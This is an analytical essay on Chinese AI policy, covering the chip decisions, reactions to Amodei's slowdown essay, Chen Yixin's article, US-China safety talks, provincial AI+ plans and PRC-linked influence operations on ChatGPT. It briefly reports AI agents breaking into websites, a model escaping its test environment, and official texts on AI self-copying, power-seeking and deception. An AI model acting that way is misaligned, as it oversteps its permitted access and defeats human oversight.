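Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing did far more damage to its technology companies than either set of AI rules has. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. In August they limited children to three hours of online games a week.

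Officials had several reasons to act. Ant's lending worried the financial regulators, Didi held data on people's movements, and tutoring fees burdened families. The Party also wanted to show very rich founders who was in charge. It accepted enormous losses for investors and a long slump in private investment as a result. Alibaba and Tencent, which now train some of China's leading models, were among the companies that lost most.

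The episode is strong evidence that Beijing will hurt its best companies for political reasons, but weaker evidence that it will knowingly fall behind in AI, because most of the crackdown happened before ChatGPT. Officials targeted payments, shopping and games while continuing to support chipmakers. Some observers thought they wanted to push money and graduates towards "harder" technologies, which would make the crackdown partly an attempt to compete better.

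Beijing eased the campaign in 2022 as the economy weakened. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, which many people took as a sign that the campaign was over.

### Turning down Nvidia's chips

The decisions on Nvidia's chips are the most direct test of the three, because Chinese laboratories say they lack computing power. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls. Two weeks later China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. When Washington decided in December to allow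 sales of the much more powerful H200, Beijing at first held up the orders and then, according to press reports, approved some.

Chinese companies gave up computing power that they could have used at once. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers gained customers who might otherwise have bought American chips, and China became a little less dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. China had good reason to fear being cut off. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

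Self-reliance differs from the other two goals because, unlike censorship, it can also help China win a race. The purchases are therefore better evidence of how urgent Beijing thinks the race is than of whether it wants to win. A leader who expected AGI within two or three years would be unlikely to turn chips away, but Beijing has behaved as though it expects the competition to last long enough for Huawei to catch up. That is hard to reconcile with putting speed above everything else, though it is compatible with wanting to win in the long run.

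### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for limits on the pace of frontier AI. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him.

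Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would "require cooperation with China". But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wanted America to keep its advantage. He asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, and crack down on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The last measure would close off one of the main ways Chinese companies get around export controls.

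The state-run Global Times replied in an editorial the next day. It said the essay looked like a plea for global security but was full of "containment provisions targeting China", and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Three days earlier the same newspaper had reported American warnings about AI without any such complaint. David Cowhig, who runs a blog of translations from Chinese, translated the report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). According to the report, three Anthropic researchers feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The website of Guangming Daily, another state newspaper, republished the report. News reports and editorials have different purposes, so the contrast proves little. But it suggests that it was the part about containing China that angered the editorial writers, since the newspaper had already printed the warnings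 of danger.

On Monday 14 September, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. He answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and would serve nobody's interest. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that he also called the American proposals part of a Cold War playbook, but the Associated Press attributes that phrase to Global Times. The difference matters a little because Guo speaks for the government, and a Global Times editorial isn't binding on anyone. In the remarks quoted by the Associated Press, Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

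Trump himself had rejected the idea by the end of that day. He called the campaign against AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said that China was the only one happy about it.

### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI in China Cyberspace, the cyberspace regulator's magazine. Many foreign readers took it as Beijing's answer. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen did not mention the calls to slow down, and a minister's article of that length was probably finished before Amodei's essay appeared.

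Chen listed six dangers, starting with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). By this he meant hostile forces using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also warned about attacks on critical infrastructure, and named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Other dangers included foreign intelligence agencies collecting data with AI, and leading countries using "national security" as an excuse to control technology and monopolise standards.

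Agence France-Presse noted that he did not discuss the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity, or whether development should slow down. He concluded from the recent war between the United States and Iran that the side with better technology now has the advantage on the battlefield. He wanted China to become independent in key technologies, including advanced chips.

Chen's most quoted sentence is about rivalry, and reporters have overstated it. Mint reported that Chen called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition". He describes it as a new arena, not the main one, for the strategic rivalry between great powers, which leaves room for older arenas such as trade and military power. Chen was still describing a serious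 competition, and a few lines later he called for a "systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities.

In the same passage he called innovation the primary driving force and security the "baseline requirement". If officials treated security literally as a minimum, they would block any product that threatened Party rule, however useful, and otherwise let companies go as fast as they liked. The chatbot rules work much like this.

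The order of Chen's list may reflect his job more than Beijing's priorities, since he runs the secret police and subversion is his ministry's business. The industry minister would presumably have started with a different threat. In April, Chen had published another list, of six threats, in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. It put foreign-backed subversion first and the technology contest between great powers last, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Still, the rest of China's record on AI also suggests that Beijing puts political control first. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise finds that the Party worries most about losing its grip on politics, and notes that Chinese leaders and technology executives had said little about runaway AI while their American counterparts were talking about it constantly.

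Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times article, quotes a harsher view from Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says Beijing approaches safety talks as an adversary and will never sacrifice data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. He is probably right that Beijing would refuse an agreement that let foreign inspectors read its companies' data or loosened its censorship. It might still accept limits on the size of training runs, which affect neither its control over data nor its censorship.

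### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The day after Chen's article, the cyberspace regulator released the 2026 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework describes risks and ways to manage them, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. The previous two editions came out in September 2024 and September 2025, so the new one was due and cannot have been a reply to Amodei.

It does show that Chinese officials have been writing about loss of control for some time. The Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published by Prothom Alo, describes the first two editions, and Mint quotes from the third.

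| Edition | What the drafters wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; a new principle is "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| September 2026 | AI is increasingly able to act on people's behalf, affect the physical world and deceive |

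After the second edition, an expert explained on the regulator's website that the new principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". Amodei's supporters fear something similar, but the drafters proposed controlling the technology better rather than developing it more slowly.

A few people have gone further in state media. In February 2026 China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the words "Better slow than sorry". Scientists had signed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, and Zeng argued that safety should come first. The editors added that they did not necessarily share his views, but a People's Daily commentator conducted the interview, so his views were evidently not forbidden.

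### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the results in similar terms. It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

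The agreement was not a response to Amodei either. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that reports in July had already announced AI safety consultations for September, the first of Trump's presidency, to look for common approaches to the most advanced models. Beijing had therefore been preparing to discuss frontier risks with the American government for at least two months when it dismissed his essay.

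How useful the channel would be depends on details that neither side has settled in public. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The two governments do need a channel. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and if such agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would want a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

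On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met again, Qiushi published the strongest warning yet. The article said that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the website LessWrong. An intelligence explosion usually means a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that progress runs out of control. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the danger described is the same under either translation.

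Matt Sheehan, one of the analysts who found that China has no national AGI target, says the November article in Qiushi contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Qiushi had already published a commentary in July, two days before Xi's speech in Shanghai, by a writer using the pen name Wen Ping, under a title meaning "Let technology always remain a human tool". The November article returns to the subject in stronger terms but does not call for a slowdown.

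Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews summed up their public positions that day in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how either country would apply them or when negotiations would begin. The only source for the one specific claim, about people staying involved in military decisions, is the US treasury secretary.

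BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Xi went ahead with the meeting even though the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Beijing evidently does not insist on relief from chip controls before it will talk about AI safety. It may still insist on relief before making concessions, but so far nobody has asked it for large ones. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

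### Why the refusal is a poor test

Amodei was in no position to make China an offer. He runs a private company, and the president of the United States rejected his proposal within two days. Chinese officials had no reason to believe that the United States would hold back if China did. The events of September are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion many Americans drew from them, that China will race whatever the United States does.

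His terms would have been a problem even with the president's support. He asked for a slowdown in which the democracies kept their lead and made it harder for China to get chips. For China, accepting would mean agreeing to stay second. A government that wanted both countries to slow down could still reject those terms and wait for better ones.

The conditional racer's invented payoffs are 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only its rival races. Suppose tighter chip controls and a permanent American lead reduce the value of mutual restraint from 4 to *x*. If *p* is the probability that the rival will really hold back, China expects *px* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Restraint is better only when *p*(*x* − 2) is greater than 1.

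| Value of mutual restraint to China (*x*) | How sure it must be that the rival will restrain |
|---|---|
| 4 (equal terms) | More than 50% |
| 3.5 | More than 67% |
| 3 | No level of trust is enough |

If accepting the terms takes just one point off China's payoff, a conditional racer refuses even when it trusts its rival completely, and an unconditional racer refuses too. A follower would still accept, because restraint now brings it 3 whatever the rival does, while racing brings at most 3. China's hostile reaction is therefore some evidence that it is not a follower, which its companies' spending already suggested. The reaction does not help tell the two kinds of racer apart.

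A better test would be an American government offer to limit both countries' largest training runs, let each verify the other's compliance, and at least pause new chip controls while the agreement was in force. Neither government has proposed anything like this. Amodei had a reason not to propose it, since he believes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that the controls are one of the main things preventing it. He may be right, but a proposal that combines restraint with containment cannot show how Beijing would respond to restraint alone.

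### Is safety talk free for a country that is behind?

The framework, the Qiushi article and Xi's remarks about human control do not, however, prove that Beijing would welcome a slowdown. A country in second place gains if everyone worries about safety and the leader slows down. It can call for caution without giving up anything, because its own models are not yet the most dangerous. If this is why China urges caution, we can infer little from its statements about what it would do if it were ahead.

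There are two reasons to doubt that the language is only a tactic. The first is that the regulator wrote in 2024 about AI competing with humans for control, two years before the heads of American laboratories proposed pacing. It did so in a technical guide for Chinese developers, which would have been an unlikely place to start a campaign to slow down OpenAI.

The second is that Beijing made so little use of its opportunity in September. If it mainly wanted American laboratories to slow down, it should have welcomed the suggestion from their own chief executives. Instead its officials and newspapers attacked the proposal. One could reply that Chinese praise would have doomed the idea in Washington, where Trump was already saying that only China was happy about it. But Global Times was still mocking the idea in late November, which was unlikely to encourage Americans to slow down. Its article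 *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* made fun of Americans "mired" in a debate over whether to slow AI "arbitrarily", and praised the fast, steady pace of Chinese progress.

A simpler explanation is that many Chinese officials and engineers believe in the danger but consider it distant or mainly an American problem. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard the apocalypse as a first-world problem, because their models still trail the American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. That difference may not last, as in August the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped its closed test environment.

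As far as outsiders can tell, Beijing has not given up speed because an AI system might escape control. It has delayed chatbots to check their politics and switched off virtual companions to protect users, but it is not known to have stopped a company from training a more powerful model. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories are moving towards the process that Qiushi warned about. Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. If officials restrained either project, that would be the first sign that they meant what they wrote enough to sacrifice speed for it. China's foreign ministry says the country is speeding up research on a broader AI law, which could contain such limits.

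Gao Wen, the computer scientist who once briefed Xi and now sits on a national advisory committee on AI, gave some idea of what they might look like. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, he said that development came first and that fear was no reason to restrict it, according to TASS, citing the South China Morning Post. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their designers' limits or change their own goals. Depending on how regulators defined those systems, the exception could cover almost nothing or include the self-improving models that worry Amodei most.

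A New York Times opinion article of 23 November predicted that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and that Americans who fear losing their lead therefore need only wait. Global Times called this fiction. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 shows that the Party can force its largest companies to comply within months, and will do so when it feels threatened. But it acted because those companies' wealth, data and influence seemed to challenge its authority. An AI system that met censorship rules and helped the economy might not alarm the Party in the same way until much later, even if the system was becoming hard to control.

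## Do official narratives drive Chinese AI policy, or follow it?

In 2026 Chinese officials warned that AI could escape human control, while Chinese companies kept training more powerful models. Gaps like this make it hard to know how much weight to give China's official narrative, the account of AI and its stakes that appears in Party and government texts, leaders' speeches and state media. The narrative could relate to policy in three ways.

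An official narrative may mobilise officials and companies, who act because the leadership has called AI strategic and would do less if it stopped saying so. The narrative may instead justify decisions already made for other reasons, such as jobs, local tax revenue or independence from foreign chips, in which case policy would stay much the same if the slogans changed. Or it may be meant for foreigners, to reassure them or slow them down, in which case it reveals little about policy inside China.

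| | Mobilisation | Justification | Foreign messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Programmes start after the slogan | Programmes exist first and take the slogan's name later | Texts appear around summits and foreign debates |
| Money and targets | New money and higher targets | Old money under a new heading | No change at home |
| Different versions | Domestic texts ask more of officials | Each office fits the slogan to its own plans | Foreign readers get a different message |

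A slogan's function can also change as it passes from the central government to companies. Beijing may issue it as an instruction, and a company may later use it as the heading on a grant application.

### AI+ in Chongqing

Premier Li Qiang put the AI+ slogan into the government's annual work report in March 2024. Seventeen months later, the State Council sent its *Opinions* on AI+ to every province and ministry. The council set targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents, and asked for more financial support without naming a sum.

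Chongqing, a large south-western city with the rank of a province, responded to the national programme within four months. In its AI+ action plan of 13 December 2025, the municipal government copied the programme's six fields almost word for word but raised the targets. The State Council wanted uptake above 70 per cent by 2027, but Chongqing promised this by 2026, and more than 80 per cent by 2027.

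The city named the departments responsible for each task and put its executive vice-mayor in charge of coordination. It did not announce a total budget, and told officials to seek money from the central government. One of its more concrete incentives, which needs no new fund, is to treat state-owned companies' spending on AI research as profit when the city judges their performance, so that this spending will not hurt a manager's appraisal.

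Chongqing's economy commission and finance bureau introduced the subsidies in February 2026. A company that completes an "industry brain", a shared data platform for one branch of manufacturing, can receive 2 million yuan. One that builds a "future factory" can get back up to 10 per cent of its investment, capped at 5 million yuan (about $700,000). In the preamble, the two offices cite a 2024 national programme for digitalising factories and the city's own earlier plans, but not the AI+ *Opinions*. Chongqing was evidently already modernising its factories, and would probably have subsidised many of these projects under another name.

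Official influence is hardest to trace in companies. Bridging News (2026) reported that on 28 February the carmaker Seres and several other private firms said they planned to invest more in Chongqing in 2026. It noted that their plans focused on "technology and intelligence", as the city's own blueprint did. Seres may have been responding to AI+, but a carmaker has to put more software into its cars anyway, and 5 million yuan is very little to a company of its size.

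The link between the slogan and companies is clearer in Shanghai. In a notice on AI+ projects, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) invited organisations to apply under headings from the State Council's text. It wanted at least 200 model projects by the end of 2027. A company with a suitable project has good reason to describe it as AI+, whether or not the slogan inspired it.

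| Step | Date | Target | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council's *Opinions* | August 2025 | Uptake above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | A call for more support, with no sum |
| Chongqing's action plan | December 2025 | Uptake above 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027 | No total; AI research counts as profit for state firms |
| Chongqing's factory subsidies | February 2026 | "Industry brains" and "future factories" | Awards of 2 million yuan; up to 5 million per factory |
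| Seres and other firms | February 2026 | More investment in the city | Their own |
| Chongqing's five-year AI plan | July 2026 | Uptake above 90% by 2030 | An industry worth 250 billion yuan |

The last row comes from the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its AI plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan lists 13 numerical indicators, with a column for their 2025 values. That column is blank for the uptake of devices and agents, so the plan gives no starting figure for the city's 70 per cent target, whose deadline was five months away. The city also still had to set up a system for monitoring AI development, as the central government had instructed.

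In Chongqing, the slogan quickly changed both targets and how departments divided their work. Its effect on spending is much harder to find. This evidence supports the mobilisation account for officials, but supports it only weakly for companies.

### Old money under new headings

Other provinces have announced large sums that turn out to be mostly existing money. In October 2025 Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, presented a plan for AI in factories with a target of over 20 billion yuan in investment by 2027. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025) reports that the province's state-owned companies had already set the money aside within a five-year plan to double their investment in manufacturing. Some of it may be going to AI because of the slogan, but it is not an extra 20 billion yuan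 of public spending.

Shandong, in the east, was more open about the difference. At a briefing in May 2025, officials expected the province to spend about a billion yuan on AI that year. Li (2025) reported in a local newspaper that only about 200 million of this came from new policies. The briefing came three months before the State Council's *Opinions*, but more than a year after Li Qiang introduced the slogan.

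Targets can also follow events. Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wants its core AI industry to earn more than a trillion yuan by 2027, according to Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*. Huanqiu puts the industry's 2025 revenue at about 680 billion yuan, after growth of at least 20 per cent. If the target and the 2025 figure cover the same companies, the industry must grow by about 21 per cent a year to meet the target, roughly as fast as it was already growing. The target mostly extends an existing trend, though it sounds more ambitious, which fits the justification account better than the mobilisation account.

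### Why provinces race each other

In July 2025, at a national conference on cities, Xi complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of project: artificial intelligence, computing power and new energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop these industries. He also criticised officials who looked at growth and the number of big projects but not at the debts they left behind.

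Xi's complaint is unusually good evidence because he was speaking to officials and describing a failure of his own system. The idea that AI was strategic came from the centre, which had been telling the provinces so since 2017, and they responded with more projects than it wanted. Chinese has a phrase for this habit, *cengceng jiama*, or "adding more at every level". Officials look loyal and energetic when they set higher targets than Beijing's, and they take a risk if they decide that their province doesn't need an AI industry, even if they are right.

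Chongqing's higher uptake targets came five months after the complaint. Shandong's plan for AI in manufacturing, reported in Huanqiu's *山东发布“人工智能+制造”行动方案* (2026), sets a 2028 goal of more than 250 billion yuan in AI industry revenue, over a tenth of the national total. Together these figures imply a national AI industry of about 2.5 trillion yuan. Zhejiang alone would have two fifths of that by 2027. The provinces probably define the industry differently, but their targets may also be inconsistent with each other.

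When provincial officials talk about getting ahead, they often mean ahead of other provinces. Yuan Yao, deputy head of Chongqing's planning commission, called AI the core force that would let the city "overtake on the bend", a common Chinese image for passing a stronger rival at a turn in the road. Chongqing Business Daily's *四大方向 加快建设AI创新应用高地* (2026) quotes him on the city's plans for robots, low-flying aircraft and other industries. Chongqing is behind Shanghai and Shenzhen in AI, and its officials want to attract investment. A foreign analyst reading the phrase in translation could easily take it for a plan to overtake the United States.

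Xi's complaint may have had some effect. Huanqiu describes the provinces' 2026 work reports as following different paths, with Hebei, for instance, wanting to support data labelling and computing centres, and Henan wanting test sites for AI in medicine and farming. But the article's headline is about a scramble for new tracks. China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026* also reports that the big provinces differ in how they use AI, but says they want to build increasingly similar industries. It cites a central call to "mobilise all societal resources" for AI+. Beijing was asking the provinces for both restraint and enthusiasm, and they could show enthusiasm more easily in a work report.

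The centre's slogans can therefore produce more racing than the centre wants, but mainly over factories, data centres and investment. This racing wastes money and can alarm foreigners. It does little to speed up the development of more capable frontier models, and may even delay them if it scatters chips among dozens of cities.

### Studies of Chinese AI discourse

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng gave the best-known academic version of the mobilisation account in a 2021 article on the securitisation of AI in China. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Zeng applied this theory to what Chinese officials wrote and said about AI, and argued that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the Party's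 concern for its own survival made this easier. He also warned that securitisation could lead to an inward-looking strategy that damaged China's other goals for AI.

His method can show how leaders presented AI and whom they were trying to influence, but not whether a mayor built a data centre because of the security language or because he wanted the investment.

Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer looked at a wider range of writers. In a study first published in 2020, they compared articles about AI on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, with coverage in the online edition of People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. They used software to sort a large number of articles by theme. They found that the public and official narratives looked alike, as both were largely positive and stressed AI's economic promise.

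This resemblance has at least three possible causes. People writing on WeChat may have taken their views from the Party, technology companies may have been promoting their own products, or censors may have removed criticism. Counting themes cannot show which of these caused the resemblance.

Both studies use material from before ChatGPT, the American chip controls of October 2022 and DeepSeek's rise to fame. Recent writing relies on fewer texts but offers more direct evidence about the people who build the models.

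ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* discusses a September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run models efficiently. Liu thought AI would probably write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. He said he kept working on it anyway because, if he slowed down, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

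In the passages ChinaTalk translates, Liu does not mention the Party's plans or the "strategic initiative". He describes a race between companies that he would lose if he alone stopped, which is much like the conditional racer's problem. One man's blog post cannot represent thousands of engineers, but its readers were overwhelmingly supportive, and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. The post suggests that competition may be driving some of the fastest work in Chinese AI with little help from the official narrative, a possibility that none of the three accounts covers.

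Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that Chinese leaders have historically treated science as the way out of foreign aggression and internal collapse, and that since Deng Xiaoping they have relied on it as the main engine of development. He says they also need to control a large and rapidly changing society, and that talk of an AI race hides both motives. If he is right, phrases about seizing the initiative express an old belief more than they create a new policy, and Beijing would push AI hard even without talk of a race. But because this belief is constant, it cannot explain why policy speeds up in some years and not others.

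### One message at home, another abroad

China's leadership tells officials to win the initiative and fix the country's weaknesses, while foreign readers are more often told that the race is a misunderstanding.

On 29 April 2026 Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, spoke at a panel in the US Capitol on the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a national halt to new data centres a month earlier, hosted the panel. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry and advises the State Council. He called the race between the US and China "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" in which they could cooperate on safety.

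His words come from *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants the United States to build more computing infrastructure. The group treats the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. Its evidence is mainly that Xue and the other Chinese speaker, Zeng Yi, had often appeared in Chinese state media, which is normal for prominent Chinese academics. Zeng had also argued in *China Daily* that superintelligence should come slowly if at all, which someone who only wanted to slow down America would be unlikely to say.

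Xue may sincerely believe the race story is wrong. Much of China's spending does not look like a race to AGI, which supports his view. But he was speaking to Americans who might slow their own country down, and he would have had reason to say the same if he thought China was racing. It would be more revealing if he told Chinese planners that their talk of fierce international competition was inaccurate.

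The most developed version of the official narrative for foreigners appeared in Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, after Xi's September visit to Washington. Edemilson Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, expects strategic competition between China and the United States to continue, but objects to the word "race", partly because American companies use it to argue for investment and light regulation. He also thinks race stories can become "performative", meaning that they help create what they describe. If each side assumes that its own restraint will only let the other get ahead, both have a reason to speed up.

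This is the conditional racer's argument, and it would be important evidence if a Chinese leader had put it in a domestic plan. But it comes from an opinion article by an outside contributor, so it shows only that Beijing's editors were willing to let foreigners read it. Paraná writes about American companies that invoke the race, but the passage does not mention Chinese officials who tell their subordinates to win the strategic initiative.

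The two messages differ, but they do not contradict each other outright. The domestic texts are about "competition" and "initiative", and someone can believe in both while rejecting a race to build the most powerful model. As with Xi's speeches to the Politburo and in Shanghai, the messages differ most clearly in what they leave out. Foreigners read less about the need to gain an advantage, and officials read less about the risk that the two sides will push each other to compete harder.

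State media have a cruder double standard on data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites an October 2025 video by the state broadcaster CGTN and a March 2026 China Daily article that blame AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. According to the institute, China covers up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centres. The contrast is fair, but American newspapers report the same complaints about electricity prices, and state newspapers often criticise rivals for things their own governments do. The outlets also published under their own names, so readers could judge the source.

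### Covert posts about American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes messages that hid their source. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it believes came from China. The first group's users posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips about data centres raising families' electricity bills. The second group's users made posts and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology, and told ChatGPT to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. A connected network on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

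Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective.

The evidence of state direction is mixed. OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre posts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients, but it does not name the clients or show that one of them ordered the posts. The same team also asked ChatGPT to write insults against a Chinese dissident, which it refused to do. The second group used vocabulary typical of China's police system and asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and traffic enforcement, but OpenAI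 could not establish which organisation its users belonged to. Both groups worked on many subjects besides American AI policy.

Some American commentators went further than OpenAI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing". Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* for the American Enterprise Institute, saw an apparent "concerted effort" by Beijing to undermine American AI, although he granted that it had little effect. The central government may have ordered the posts, but a contractor could also have picked the subject to please a provincial client that wanted to please Beijing, just as provinces announce AI targets without being asked.

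OpenAI has its own interest in the matter, because it depends on new data centres and the X network attacked it by name. It notes that the attacks followed a Party meeting in October 2025 that had raised AI's priority. The timing is suggestive but does not establish a link. OpenAI's finding that the posts reached almost nobody is more credible, because a successful foreign campaign would have better supported its cause.

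Even proof that Beijing had ordered everything would not settle whether China races unconditionally. A country that races unconditionally and one that races only if its rival does would both want the rival to build fewer data centres.

### How foreign readers go wrong

Official texts leave out most of the arguments against them. Bequelin notes that the authorities have kept strict controls on the media, universities and online speech. In his post, Liu, an engineer at China's most famous AI laboratory, began to describe a future in which AI made everyone better off, compared it to communism, and then stopped because he was worried about the censors. If Liu is this careful, an official who thinks his province's AI plan is a waste of money will probably not say so in public.

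Foreigners therefore see more agreement than there is. Some disagreement does become public, as Zeng Yi's interview shows, and a complaint is safer to repeat once Xi has made it. But the lack of public opposition to a slogan is not evidence that officials believe in it.

Readers also mistake plans for results, as Zilan Qian, now at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk. She asked why so many people in Washington think China is catching up when its models repeatedly measure months behind in general ability. She blames three mistakes: taking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. The ambitions often come from central policy documents.

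Her clearest example is data, where foreigners often wrongly infer a Chinese advantage because China's leaders call it a strategic asset. American and Chinese laboratories begin by training on much the same mostly Western internet, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. Many of the recent gains come from later training, which needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is at a very early stage despite signals from the central government. Chongqing's five-year plan could encourage the same mistake, since it aims to increase the city's "high-quality datasets" from 85 to 5,000 by 2030. That target counts datasets but doesn't show whether anyone could train a better model with them.

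Electricity illustrates the second mistake. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power is of limited use without advanced chips. Stories about star researchers returning from America illustrate the third. Qian cites research showing that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

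*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article published during Xi's visit to Washington, overstates an official Chinese target. It describes China's goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, and adds that America has nothing like this. The State Council's target covers only the uptake of smart devices and agents. The error is more telling because VandeHei otherwise recognises China's weaknesses, including its ageing population and inferior chips.

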